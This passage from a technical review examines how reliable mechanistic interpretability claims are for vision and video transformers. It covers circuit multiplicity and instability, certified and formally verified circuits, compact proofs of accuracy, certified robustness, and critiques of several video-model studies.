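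The analyst can distinguish the circuits with a different intervention, forcing one head to 1 on a photograph without a dog. When A is forced to 1, the full model outputs "dog" but the circuit with only B outputs "no dog", which rules that circuit out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving the circuit with both heads.

This matters if B responds to grass, and grass appears in exactly the test photographs that contain dogs. An analyst who found A first would report that the model recognises the dog, and would miss the shortcut.

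Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted alternative explanations for tiny MLPs. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates per circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

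Nobody can count circuits this way in a ViT, and the numbers may not scale simply. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so a model with 1,000 classes may be more constrained than a toy network of the same size.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the response that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to weaken a typographic attack, but it is no use to someone who needs to know that a model doesn't rely on grass, because a circuit without the attention head for grass can be just as faithful as one with it.

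### Circuits that change with the sample and the settings

Even if one circuit is best, a search on a limited sample may not find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the search on each. The average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.561. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799.

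Some of this variation came from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge differed between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. EAP estimates of these effects varied more, with a standard deviation often above the mean.

The settings could matter even more. On one task, two configurations of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges in Llama. The circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of inputs, respectively, but the circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

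Many of the circuits in this study, however, matched the full model poorly. Those from bootstrapped data disagreed with it on 44% of inputs on average, so their instability is weaker evidence against circuit discovery than instability among accurate circuits would be. The paper tentatively suggests that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrapped datasets to be called stable. Vi-CD's circuits in ViTs had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8 between sets of photographs, so most would fall short. Even meeting the threshold would not guarantee stability, which requires a mathematical certificate.

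Better estimates can make circuit discovery more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes CEAP, a method that found more stable circuits than EAP-IG in GPT-2 and Pythia models at similar faithfulness. The paper also found that different prompt templates for the same task activated distinct circuits. Different photographs of the same class might also activate distinct circuits. If collies in fields and collies in kitchens did, a search that pooled them would mix two circuits.

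The faithfulness score can also change with the ablation method. Miller and colleagues re-tested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for identifying who receives an object in a sentence. Replacing activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and averaging over more prompts gave higher scores. Some choices produced scores above 100% or below 0%. A ViT study that reports a circuit as 90% faithful therefore has to specify how it ablated the rest of the model.

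### Simplified models on new data

Circuits and models that run on an SAE's reconstructions are both simplified versions of a model. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models stay accurate on new kinds of data. They trained transformers on balanced brackets and code completion, then simplified the internal representations with dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified models matched the originals better on familiar data than on tests of generalisation. On the new data, the simplified models sometimes failed where the originals succeeded, and sometimes did better than the originals.

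A simplified model is more dangerous to a claim of reliability when it does better than the full model. For example, a circuit might recognise collies by their shape and still work on photographs of them in snow. An analyst might conclude that the ViT will work there too, although the full model also relies on grass through parts that the circuit leaves out. Running the full model on the snow photographs would expose the difference. The experiments involved no images, but the same risk applies to any simplified model that researchers have checked only on familiar data.

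### Success through an unused pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation, because features may not line up with whole heads or neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network copies an input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden numbers:

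$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is 0 for every input, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The input 1 has activation (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch it with the activation for the input 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried the input. But the difference along this direction came from $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and the patch transferred part of it to $h_2$, which is normally inactive.

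Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in an MLP of GPT-2 small. Patching one learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%.

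The experiment used a language model, but the algebra also applies to ViTs. The MLPs in ViT-B have the same dimensions as those in GPT-2 small. Their second layer maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the MLP's output, which allows for many such directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They applied the check to $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine in the toy network. Removing the part of $h_3$ that does not affect the output reduced the direction's effect by 80%, so a correct explanation would fail the check.

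That figure depends on patching with the shortened direction at its reduced length. If the direction is rescaled to length one, patching with it transfers the input completely. The same is true of the shortened version of the misleading direction, because both are multiples of (0, 2, 1). The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues object, more persuasively, that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure logits, for the same reason as Heimersheim and Nanda.

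Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. In the language models they studied, patching the direction often changed the output more. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. Training a direction to have a large effect favours such parts, and changing only the training objective removed most of the excess. If a researcher trains a "grass" direction in a ViT and it has a larger effect than the whole activation, the larger effect is not stronger evidence that the model uses grass.

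### Controls for a ViT study

Suppose a study claims that a ViT recognises collies partly by grass, and presents a circuit of 200 edges as evidence. It should report these controls:

| Control | What to report |
|---|---|
| Random circuit | The scores of random 200-edge circuits whose edges are about as active as the chosen ones |
| Random network | The result of the same search on at least 20 ViTs with random weights |
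| Held-out data | The accuracy of the circuit and the full model on photographs not used in the search, including collies on snow and carpet |
| Repeated seeds | The overlap between circuits from resampled photographs, and between SAEs trained from different random starts if the circuit uses them |
| Rival hypothesis | How well another named explanation, such as a response to the colour green, predicts the same interventions |

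A ViT with completely random weights can't recognise collies, so outperforming it may be easy. Randomising one block at a time tests more specifically whether the result depends on what that block learned. Neither test requires training another ViT.

Testing the rival hypothesis takes the most thought, because the analyst has to find images that can distinguish the two explanations. To check whether the circuit responds to grass or to the colour green, she could photograph the same collie on green carpet and on dry, yellow grass. If patching in the circuit's activations from the carpet photograph raises the collie score and patching them in from the dry grass photograph does not, the circuit probably carries information about colour, and the label "grass" is wrong.

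## Mathematical guarantees for circuits and for models

Researchers have begun to prove statements about circuits. A proof can cover every case in a defined set, whereas controls and repeated runs test only the cases that someone tries. How much a proof establishes about reliability depends on the set, which may contain edits to the photographs used to find a circuit, small changes to the pixels of one image, or every input a model can receive.

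### Certified circuits

Circuits for the same behaviour vary with the sample of photographs, so Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, looked for the parts that don't depend on it. Their method adapts randomised smoothing, which runs a procedure many times on randomly altered inputs and goes by the vote instead of any single result. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they did the following:

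1. Take 50 photographs of the class and delete each with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Run an ordinary circuit search on the rest. The main one scores each channel by its relevance to the class and keeps the highest-scoring share in every layer.
3. Repeat this with 1,000 random deletions and count how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Include a component if its true inclusion rate is above 0.95 with high confidence, exclude it if its exclusion rate is, and otherwise abstain. Abstained components stay out of the circuit.

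The count comes from a sample, and the statistical test has to hold for thousands of components at once, so a component needs about 980 of the 1,000 votes. Repeating the search adds little computing time because the program scores each photograph once and reuses the scores. On ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the whole procedure took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 for a single search.

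The theorem gives the number of edits to the dataset that the guarantee covers. An edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph. With deletion probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$ and threshold $\tau$, the number is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For the values above, log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to 1. The guarantee covers one edit among 50 photographs.

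The formula follows from a worst-case argument. If someone edits $r$ photographs, a random deletion removes all of them with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}^{\,r}$, and the edits don't affect those runs. At worst, all the remaining runs change their votes. A component with an inclusion rate of 0.95 therefore keeps at least 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 after one edit, which is still a majority. After two edits the worst case is 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

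The theorem states that a certified decision stays the same after the edit, but this argument proves only that the majority stays on the same side. Suppose a neuron has an inclusion rate of 0.98, and someone adds a photograph that makes the search drop the neuron whenever that photograph is present. The new rate is 0.6 × 0.98, or about 0.59. The neuron is still included more often than not, but the method now abstains, and the neuron leaves the circuit. The proof does rule out a move from certified inclusion to certified exclusion.

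### Why 94% is not the model's accuracy

Anani and colleagues tested each circuit by setting all other channels to zero and measuring accuracy on photographs of the circuit's class. The table gives the results for ResNet-101 at whichever circuit size scored best.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
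| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred photographs) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits were also about half the size of the ordinary ones, using 34% of the channels compared with 70%. The ImageNet scores come from the same 50 photographs per class that the search used, so they are not a test on new data.

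The 94% score on ImageNet-A doesn't mean that the model has become robust. Using the crocodile circuit requires already knowing that the picture shows a crocodile, and as in Vi-CD's one-class test, always answering "crocodile" would score 100%. The full model has to choose among 1,000 classes without that information, and it still gets 93% of these photographs wrong. The ordinary circuits reached 60% without certification, so more than half of the apparent gain came from restricting the network to channels chosen for one class.

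The last row of the table makes the constant-answer explanation more plausible. No ImageNet class is correct for an ImageNet-O picture, so a score of 98% means the circuits almost always output a class the picture didn't show. A fair test of robustness would run all the circuits on every photograph, pick an answer for each photograph by a fixed rule, and compare the accuracy of those answers with the full model's.

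One control does support the method. Including every channel that won a simple majority of the same 1,000 votes gave clearly lower accuracy than requiring near-unanimity, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gains over ordinary circuits. Pictures of what the channels respond to offer tentative support too. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces, while many of the channels the method abstained on responded to hands and wrists.

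But requiring near-unanimity removes only cues that vary between photographs. If all 50 collies stand on grass, a grass channel will win the vote in almost every run and the method will certify it. A channel that drops out of the circuit also remains in the model and can still affect the answer.

The guarantee also holds for ViTs, but the large gain in circuit accuracy seen with ResNets does not carry over to ViT-B/16, whose results appear in an appendix. The search covered the 768 output channels of each of the 12 MLPs, or 9,216 components, and left out the attention heads. On all five datasets, the best certified circuits were within about two percentage points of the best ordinary ones in accuracy.

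A stronger guarantee needs more photographs. With a deletion probability of 0.99, the formula covers 59 edits, but a set of 50 photographs shrinks to an average of half a photograph per run. With 1,000 photographs per class, about ten remain, and certified circuits on ResNet-101 beat ordinary ones on all five datasets even at this setting. The 59 edits are 5.9% of the 1,000 photographs, compared with 2% for one edit in 50.

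### Verified circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something different. Their circuit stays fixed while the image changes. For a model $G$, a circuit $C$ and the correct class $k$, they require

$$\left| f_G(z)_k - f_C(z)_k \right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, and $z$ is any image whose pixel values each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. The two logits must stay within $\delta$ of each other on every such image, and there are infinitely many such images if pixel values can be any real number.

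To check this, the researchers join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and give it to a verifier. The verifier calculates bounds on every number in the network, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. The search starts with the full model and goes through the components one at a time, removing each only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement.

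On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an ordinary search that checked only the original images took about a quarter of a second. Only 46.5% of the circuits it found met the requirement under every permitted change to the images, even though the changes were almost invisible. The verified search took about 50 minutes per circuit, and its circuits always met the requirement, as its design ensures. They were similar in size to the ordinary ones (19 filters against 16). On a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, only 9.5% of the ordinary circuits passed. Agreement on the tested images is therefore weak evidence of agreement even on images that look identical to them.

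The permitted changes have to be tiny. When Hadad and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 on handwritten digits, the average circuit grew from 16 neurons to 29, which is most of the network. Each circuit also covers only three images and their near-copies, and a photograph of the same object from another angle falls far outside that set. The tolerance for CIFAR-10 was two logits, which may be enough for the circuit and the model to predict different classes, and even when they agree, both can be wrong.

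The same paper shows why removing components one at a time can leave useless parts in a circuit. Suppose one component gives the right answer by itself, and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the two makes the answer wrong, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would leave the answer right. Vi-CD also tests edges one at a time, so it could keep such a pair.

The network with the most components in these tests had 72 filters. A traffic-sign classifier had more weights, about 273,000 based on its listed layers, but ViT-B/16 has roughly 300 times as many. None of the networks was a transformer. Attention is hard to verify because it multiplies queries by keys, and the verifier has only a range of possible values for each. The ranges widen with each multiplication, and softmax and layer normalisation add further error.

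Three papers on language models have tried to get around this. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) bounded attention weights under tiny changes to the token vectors. They tested two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as detecting repeated names. One head provably kept its main target on all 60 prompts, but both did so together on only one. The method also ran on GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). Results that span several layers rely on an error estimate from samples, so they are weaker than a full proof.

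In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) directly verified circuits in a model of about 8,000 parameters. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, Somani had to remove the normalisation, replace attention heads with short programs and retrain part of what was left. The resulting circuit for closing quotation marks has three edges and provably works on 1,280 fixed prompts. The proof applies only to the rebuilt model, so the original might fail on the same prompts.

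In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied SAEs, which many circuits depend on. They tested whether the 20 most active features in layer 6 of GPT-2 stay in the top 20 when words are replaced with synonyms, and could prove this for only two or three of them. Part of the reason is the model itself, which changed its prediction for 21% of sentences after a single synonym replacement. The verifier could handle only one layer at a time.

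### Compact proofs of accuracy

A proof can also concern the model's accuracy, and a mechanistic explanation can make that proof shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation.

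The researchers found that the models solve the task with a single attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The first shortcut uses only the model's general structure. If a model is right on certain simplified inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed inputs made from them. The shortest proofs also use details of the mechanism, for example by treating attention as depending only on the size of the number. Wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst case.

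| Proof | Proven accuracy (average) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use the model's structure | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second, but guarantees only 70% accuracy for models that are almost always right. Gross and colleagues use the gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy to measure the quality of the explanation behind a proof. Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful account of the model gives a higher bound.

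Researchers can therefore use compact proofs to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) did so for small networks trained on abstract algebra, and the more complete explanation gave the tighter bound. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to MLPs, which the first models lacked.

Size is again the obstacle. The models that Gross and colleagues studied have about 8,300 parameters. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to generate proofs automatically for a language model with 33 million, using a dictionary of features shared by all layers. If $\varepsilon_{\ell}$ is the error bound after layer $\ell$, then

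$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + e_\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can stretch an error and $e_\ell$ is the error it adds. If each of 12 layers could double an error, the first one would grow 4,096-fold in the bound, even if errors mostly cancelled out in practice. The researchers obtained useful bounds within single MLPs but none for the whole model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that both compact proofs and verified circuits remain confined to small models.

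Even with better proofs, a guarantee about images would need a formal definition of the images it covers. The four-number task has a complete list of equally likely inputs, so accuracy has an exact meaning there, but nobody has formally defined the set of all photographs of collies in snow. For a finite test set, such as ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, running the model takes little compute and gives the exact accuracy. A compact proof would be useful for a set too large to run, but someone would first have to describe that set mathematically.

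### Certifying the classifier itself

Certified robustness skips the explanation and proves that a classifier's answer stays the same under defined changes to the image. Randomised smoothing, which researchers first used for this purpose, adds random noise to many copies of a photograph and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, the answer can't change for any alteration of length less than

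$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 1.16. Spread evenly over a colour photograph 224 pixels wide, with values from 0 to 1, that is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in each value. The guarantee applies to the vote, so anyone who wants it has to use the vote in place of the original classifier.

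According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), the best certified accuracy on ImageNet comes from methods that first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model. The paper's own method is 9 to 12 times faster. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applied smoothing to heatmaps. On ViT-B/16, it certified few pixels of gradient-based maps, but many more of maps made by covering random parts of the image. Such a certificate shows only that the map is stable, so a certified map can still be wrong.

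Other defences deal with adversarial patches, which are small areas that an attacker can fill with anything. The defender prepares a set of masks so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. The proof relies on that masked copy being the same with or without the attack. These defences often use ViTs, and *MRCert* (2026) reports that ViTs give the best results in many of them. With patches covering 2% of the image, *CertMask* (2025) reports 84.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.5% robust accuracy for a ViT. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 45.5% to 70.1% for five other methods on ImageNet with patches of that size.

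| Method | What the proof guarantees | Over which changes | Largest model | Claim of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified circuits | The majority vote on each certified component stays the same | Edits to the photographs or prompts used in the search | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters); in vision, ViT-B/16 (86 million) | None directly |
| Verified circuits | The circuit's output stays close to the model's | Tiny pixel changes to given images | About 273,000 parameters | Right evidence, as partial support |
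| Bounds on attention | A head keeps its main target | Tiny changes to token vectors | GPT-2 medium (355 million), partly by sampling | None directly |
| Compact proofs | Accuracy is at least a stated figure | All inputs from a defined distribution | About 8,300 parameters in Gross and colleagues' study | Accuracy under shift, if the new conditions have a formal definition |
| Certified classifiers | The answer stays correct | Small changes to the whole image, or patches up to a set size | Full ViT classifiers | Accuracy under attack, for those changes |

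Only the last method currently proves one of the five claims for a working ViT. Its guarantee covers only the permitted changes, so a 2% certificate doesn't apply to a handwritten sign that covers a tenth of the picture. The guarantee also doesn't show which parts of the image the model uses. A certified classifier could still recognise collies by the grass, and relying on grass might even make certification easier, since a small patch can't hide a field. None of these methods bounds the rate of serious failures in use.

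## Studies of video transformers

A video transformer has the same kinds of layers as an image ViT, so researchers can study it with the same methods, but its tokens cover stretches of time as well as patches of space. The ViViT model in the first study below takes 32 frames and cuts them into blocks two frames deep, which gives 3,136 tokens. Some important information in a video, such as whether a ball is rolling left or right, may not be visible in any single frame. A feature that seems to represent motion may instead respond to a static cue that correlates with it, such as the ball's position.

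Patching is also harder, because it needs two clips that differ in only one event. To edit a ball out of a video, an editor has to remove the ball, its shadow and its reflection from every frame. Two real recordings also differ in the people, the camera angle and the timing. If the same event happens half a second later in one of them, it falls in different tokens, and copying a token from one clip to the other may replace a ball with an empty floor. Simulated videos avoid these problems, but they look less like the videos the models were trained on.

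Joseph and colleagues built their Prisma toolkit partly for video. It supports ViViT and V-JEPA, including their block-shaped tokens, and lets researchers store activations, ablate parts of a model and train SAEs. But their own findings and the trained SAEs they list come from two image models, CLIP and DINO. They found that replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss, possibly because the SAE removed noise.

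### A strike and a gutter ball

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) examines whether a ViViT trained to classify 400 human actions also represents an action's outcome. The study used two ten-second bowling clips, one of a strike and one of a gutter ball. The model labelled both "bowling", which is correct because none of its classes describes the outcome. In the strike clip, one attention head in layer 10 tracked the ball, then its attention shifted to the pins at impact. In the gutter-ball clip, its attention moved from the gutter to the untouched pins.

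Linear probes on the class token distinguished the two clips with 100% accuracy from layer 0. Chereddy calls this result misleading because the probe could use any superficial difference between the clips. The study therefore measured the difference between the two sets of activations, $\Delta = a_{\text{strike}} - a_{\text{gutter}}$. Its average length grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at layer 11, and Chereddy concluded that the model was amplifying a representation of the outcome.

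But the difference between any two clips might grow in this way, because each layer adds to the residual stream and its vectors can get longer with depth. Two activations of the same length $L$ with an angle $\theta$ between them are $2L\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. If the vectors became 3.3 times longer, the distance would grow from 75 to 250 without any change in the angle. The study has no baseline, such as a comparison of two strikes or two gutter balls.

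Chereddy next zeroed the 313 tokens, a tenth of the total, that contributed most to the "bowling" logit. The logit fell by only 0.34 on the strike clip and 0.02 on the gutter clip, and the next class stayed more than seven points behind. Chereddy takes this as evidence that the outcome signal is independent of the classification. But the experiment measured only the class logits, not whether the outcome signal survived. The result could also mean simply that the rest of the bowling alley was enough to identify the action.

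The last experiment copied the output of one attention block or MLP from the strike run into the gutter run. Chereddy measured the resulting change at layer 11, $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$, as a percentage of the full difference there:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{patch}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{\text{patch}} \cdot \Delta) \times 100$$

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
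|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% |

Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and MLPs compose it into the concept of success. MLPs score higher in six of the seven layers, but by only about two points in layer 7, and attention scores higher in layer 10. A larger effect also doesn't show that MLPs do a different kind of work from attention.

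The formula can overstate recovery. If a patch moves the activation even slightly towards the strike, the formula counts the full length of the movement as recovery, including any sideways part. For example, if the true difference is (10, 0) and a patch moves the activation by (1, 5), the formula gives 51%, although the patch covered only 10% of the distance towards the strike. The 14 figures in the table add up to 672%, so they can't be separate shares of one signal. Redundancy between the blocks could explain this, but so could patches that only disturb the run. Patching from a second gutter-ball clip would show how large that disturbance is.

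Chereddy acknowledges that a single pair of clips can't rule out the influence of scene-specific details such as background texture. The results also come from one random seed, which fixed the sampling of frames, so the same two clips might give different figures with another seed. The study's account of how video models represent outcomes is best treated as a hypothesis.

### Outcomes across many clips

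*Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) studied four video encoders with 384 attention heads each: V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2. The two VideoMAE models learned by reconstructing hidden parts of videos. The tests of outcomes used 1,000 clips of people handling objects. Half showed a successful action, such as tearing or opening something, and half showed a failed or pretended one.

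To rank the heads, the researchers removed a random quarter of them by replacing their outputs with averages, then trained a new linear classifier to distinguish ten kinds of action. They repeated this 3,000 times and measured each head's importance as the average loss of accuracy in the trials that removed it. They then removed the most or least important quarter and tested other tasks, including identifying the outcome and whether an object moved left or right. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

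| Model | Direction, top quarter removed | Outcome, top quarter removed | Outcome, bottom quarter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −31.1 | −19.3 | +2.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −20.7 | −16.1 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | −10.0 | −11.8 | +2.1 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −8.9 | −6.1 | +3.2 |

This is much stronger evidence than one pair of clips, because the classifiers were tested on 280 unseen clips. But it gives no sign of a separate circuit for outcomes, since heads ranked on one task mattered for all the others. The researchers also trained a new classifier after each removal, so these results, like other probe results, don't show what a deployed model would use.

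Ranking heads individually missed some of their combined effect. In V-JEPA, removing the quarter of heads with the shortest spatial attention range lowered the action-task score by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 for the quarter ranked most important. Giving the short-range heads a fixed attention pattern for all videos recovered 56% of the loss, so much of their contribution doesn't require attention that adapts to the video.

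Yang and colleagues also found modest support for Chereddy's emphasis on MLPs. When they removed a head, the size of the resulting change predicted the head's importance better if measured after the following MLP than before it, but the rank correlations were only 0.21 and 0.05 in magnitude.

### Direction and physical events

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) used matched simulated videos of possible and impossible events that differ only at a single break point, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, probes could barely tell the two apart. About a third of the way through the model, their accuracy rose sharply from around 50% to between 85% and 95%, then fell again towards the output.

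The researchers also rendered 392 videos of a rolling ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions for each combination. Probes could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

Varying the starting position matters because an object's position can reveal its direction of motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), which used a different set of clips, reports that a probe identified the direction with 97.4% accuracy from SigLIP, an image model, and 98.8% from V-JEPA. The object's position at the first time step was enough to identify the direction. The gap between the models was wider for telling whether a clip ran forwards or backwards, with 65.3% accuracy from SigLIP and 80.8% from V-JEPA.

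Joseph and colleagues tested what the physics probes depended on by blocking attention between nearby tokens in the layers where direction becomes readable and rescaling the remaining weights.

| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
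| Within 3 patches and 1 time step, combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

These results are good evidence that both kinds of information depend on local attention. However, the stronger interventions are not very selective. The clips had only eight time steps, so blocking attention within three steps cuts each token off from four to seven of them. The ImageNet scores show that the damage wasn't general, but classifying a photograph requires no information from other moments, so the scores don't show that the damage was specific to physics.

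Steering the represented direction of motion required changing many dimensions together. When the researchers changed one probe direction, the decoded motion was still more than 80 degrees from the target. Changing all the probe directions at layer 8 brought the error below half a degree. An analyst who edited a single "moving left" feature and saw no effect could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent motion.

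The opposite mistake is also possible. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a probe for impossible events on layer 5 of VideoMAE and added its weight vector $w$ to the activations. This pushed the probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1, or to 0 when Alam subtracted the vector. But the same probe measured the result, and its score changes by simple algebra:

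$$w \cdot \left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) = w \cdot h + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

A large enough $\alpha$ has to succeed, even if the rest of the model does not use that direction. Adding the vector at layers 6 to 11 could not have had any effect, because the probe takes its input from layer 5, but Alam takes the lack of effect as evidence that the physics representation is localised in earlier layers. A fairer test would measure something downstream, such as VideoMAE's reconstruction of hidden patches.

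### Features that flicker

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, so a feature can disappear between frames even when the scene hardly changes. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) measured this on DINOv2, applied to video one frame at a time. The average correlation between neighbouring frames was 0.435 for the raw activations but 0.277 for the SAE features. Their SAE keeps only the 64 most active features for each token, so a feature that moves from 64th to 65th place is set to zero. An edit to a "pushing hand" feature could therefore miss some of the frames that show the hand.

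Rewarding the SAE for using the same features in consecutive frames reduced the flicker. One version reached a correlation of 0.462, but the share of variance it explained fell from 45.4% to 28.1%. In another version, removing the ten features that an action classifier weighted most heavily lowered its accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features did not lower it. Removing the top 100 lowered it less, to 16.1%, so the features' effects don't add up. These edits changed the classifier's input, not the video model. Classification was almost as accurate with an SAE whose decoder was random and fixed (19.6%) as with a trained one (19.7%).

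Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, trained an SAE on V-JEPA 2 using first-person videos. A linear classifier trained to detect whether an object changed state, for example in shape or composition, reached an AUC of 0.751 with SAE features and 0.702 with the original activations. But the classifier had 16 times as many inputs with the SAE features, and the comparison used a single split of the data, so the gain may not come from better features.

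Tjitrahardja then examined the ten features whose activity rose most around the moment of change, using five clips for each. Five of the features showed a recurring pattern, such as a hand shifting its grip on an object. In the clips examined, the feature peaked near the change, when hands are likely to be moving objects anyway. Across all the clips with a change, the timing of a feature's peak correlated only weakly with the timing of the change (at most 0.15 in magnitude).

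### Relying on one frame or on the scene

A video model can take shortcuts that ignore time, such as answering from one frame or from the setting. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) tested for the single-frame shortcut in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* by shuffling the frames or repeating one frame throughout the clip. One benchmark groups two possible and two impossible clips into a scene, and counts the scene as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. A random ranking would be correct one time in six.

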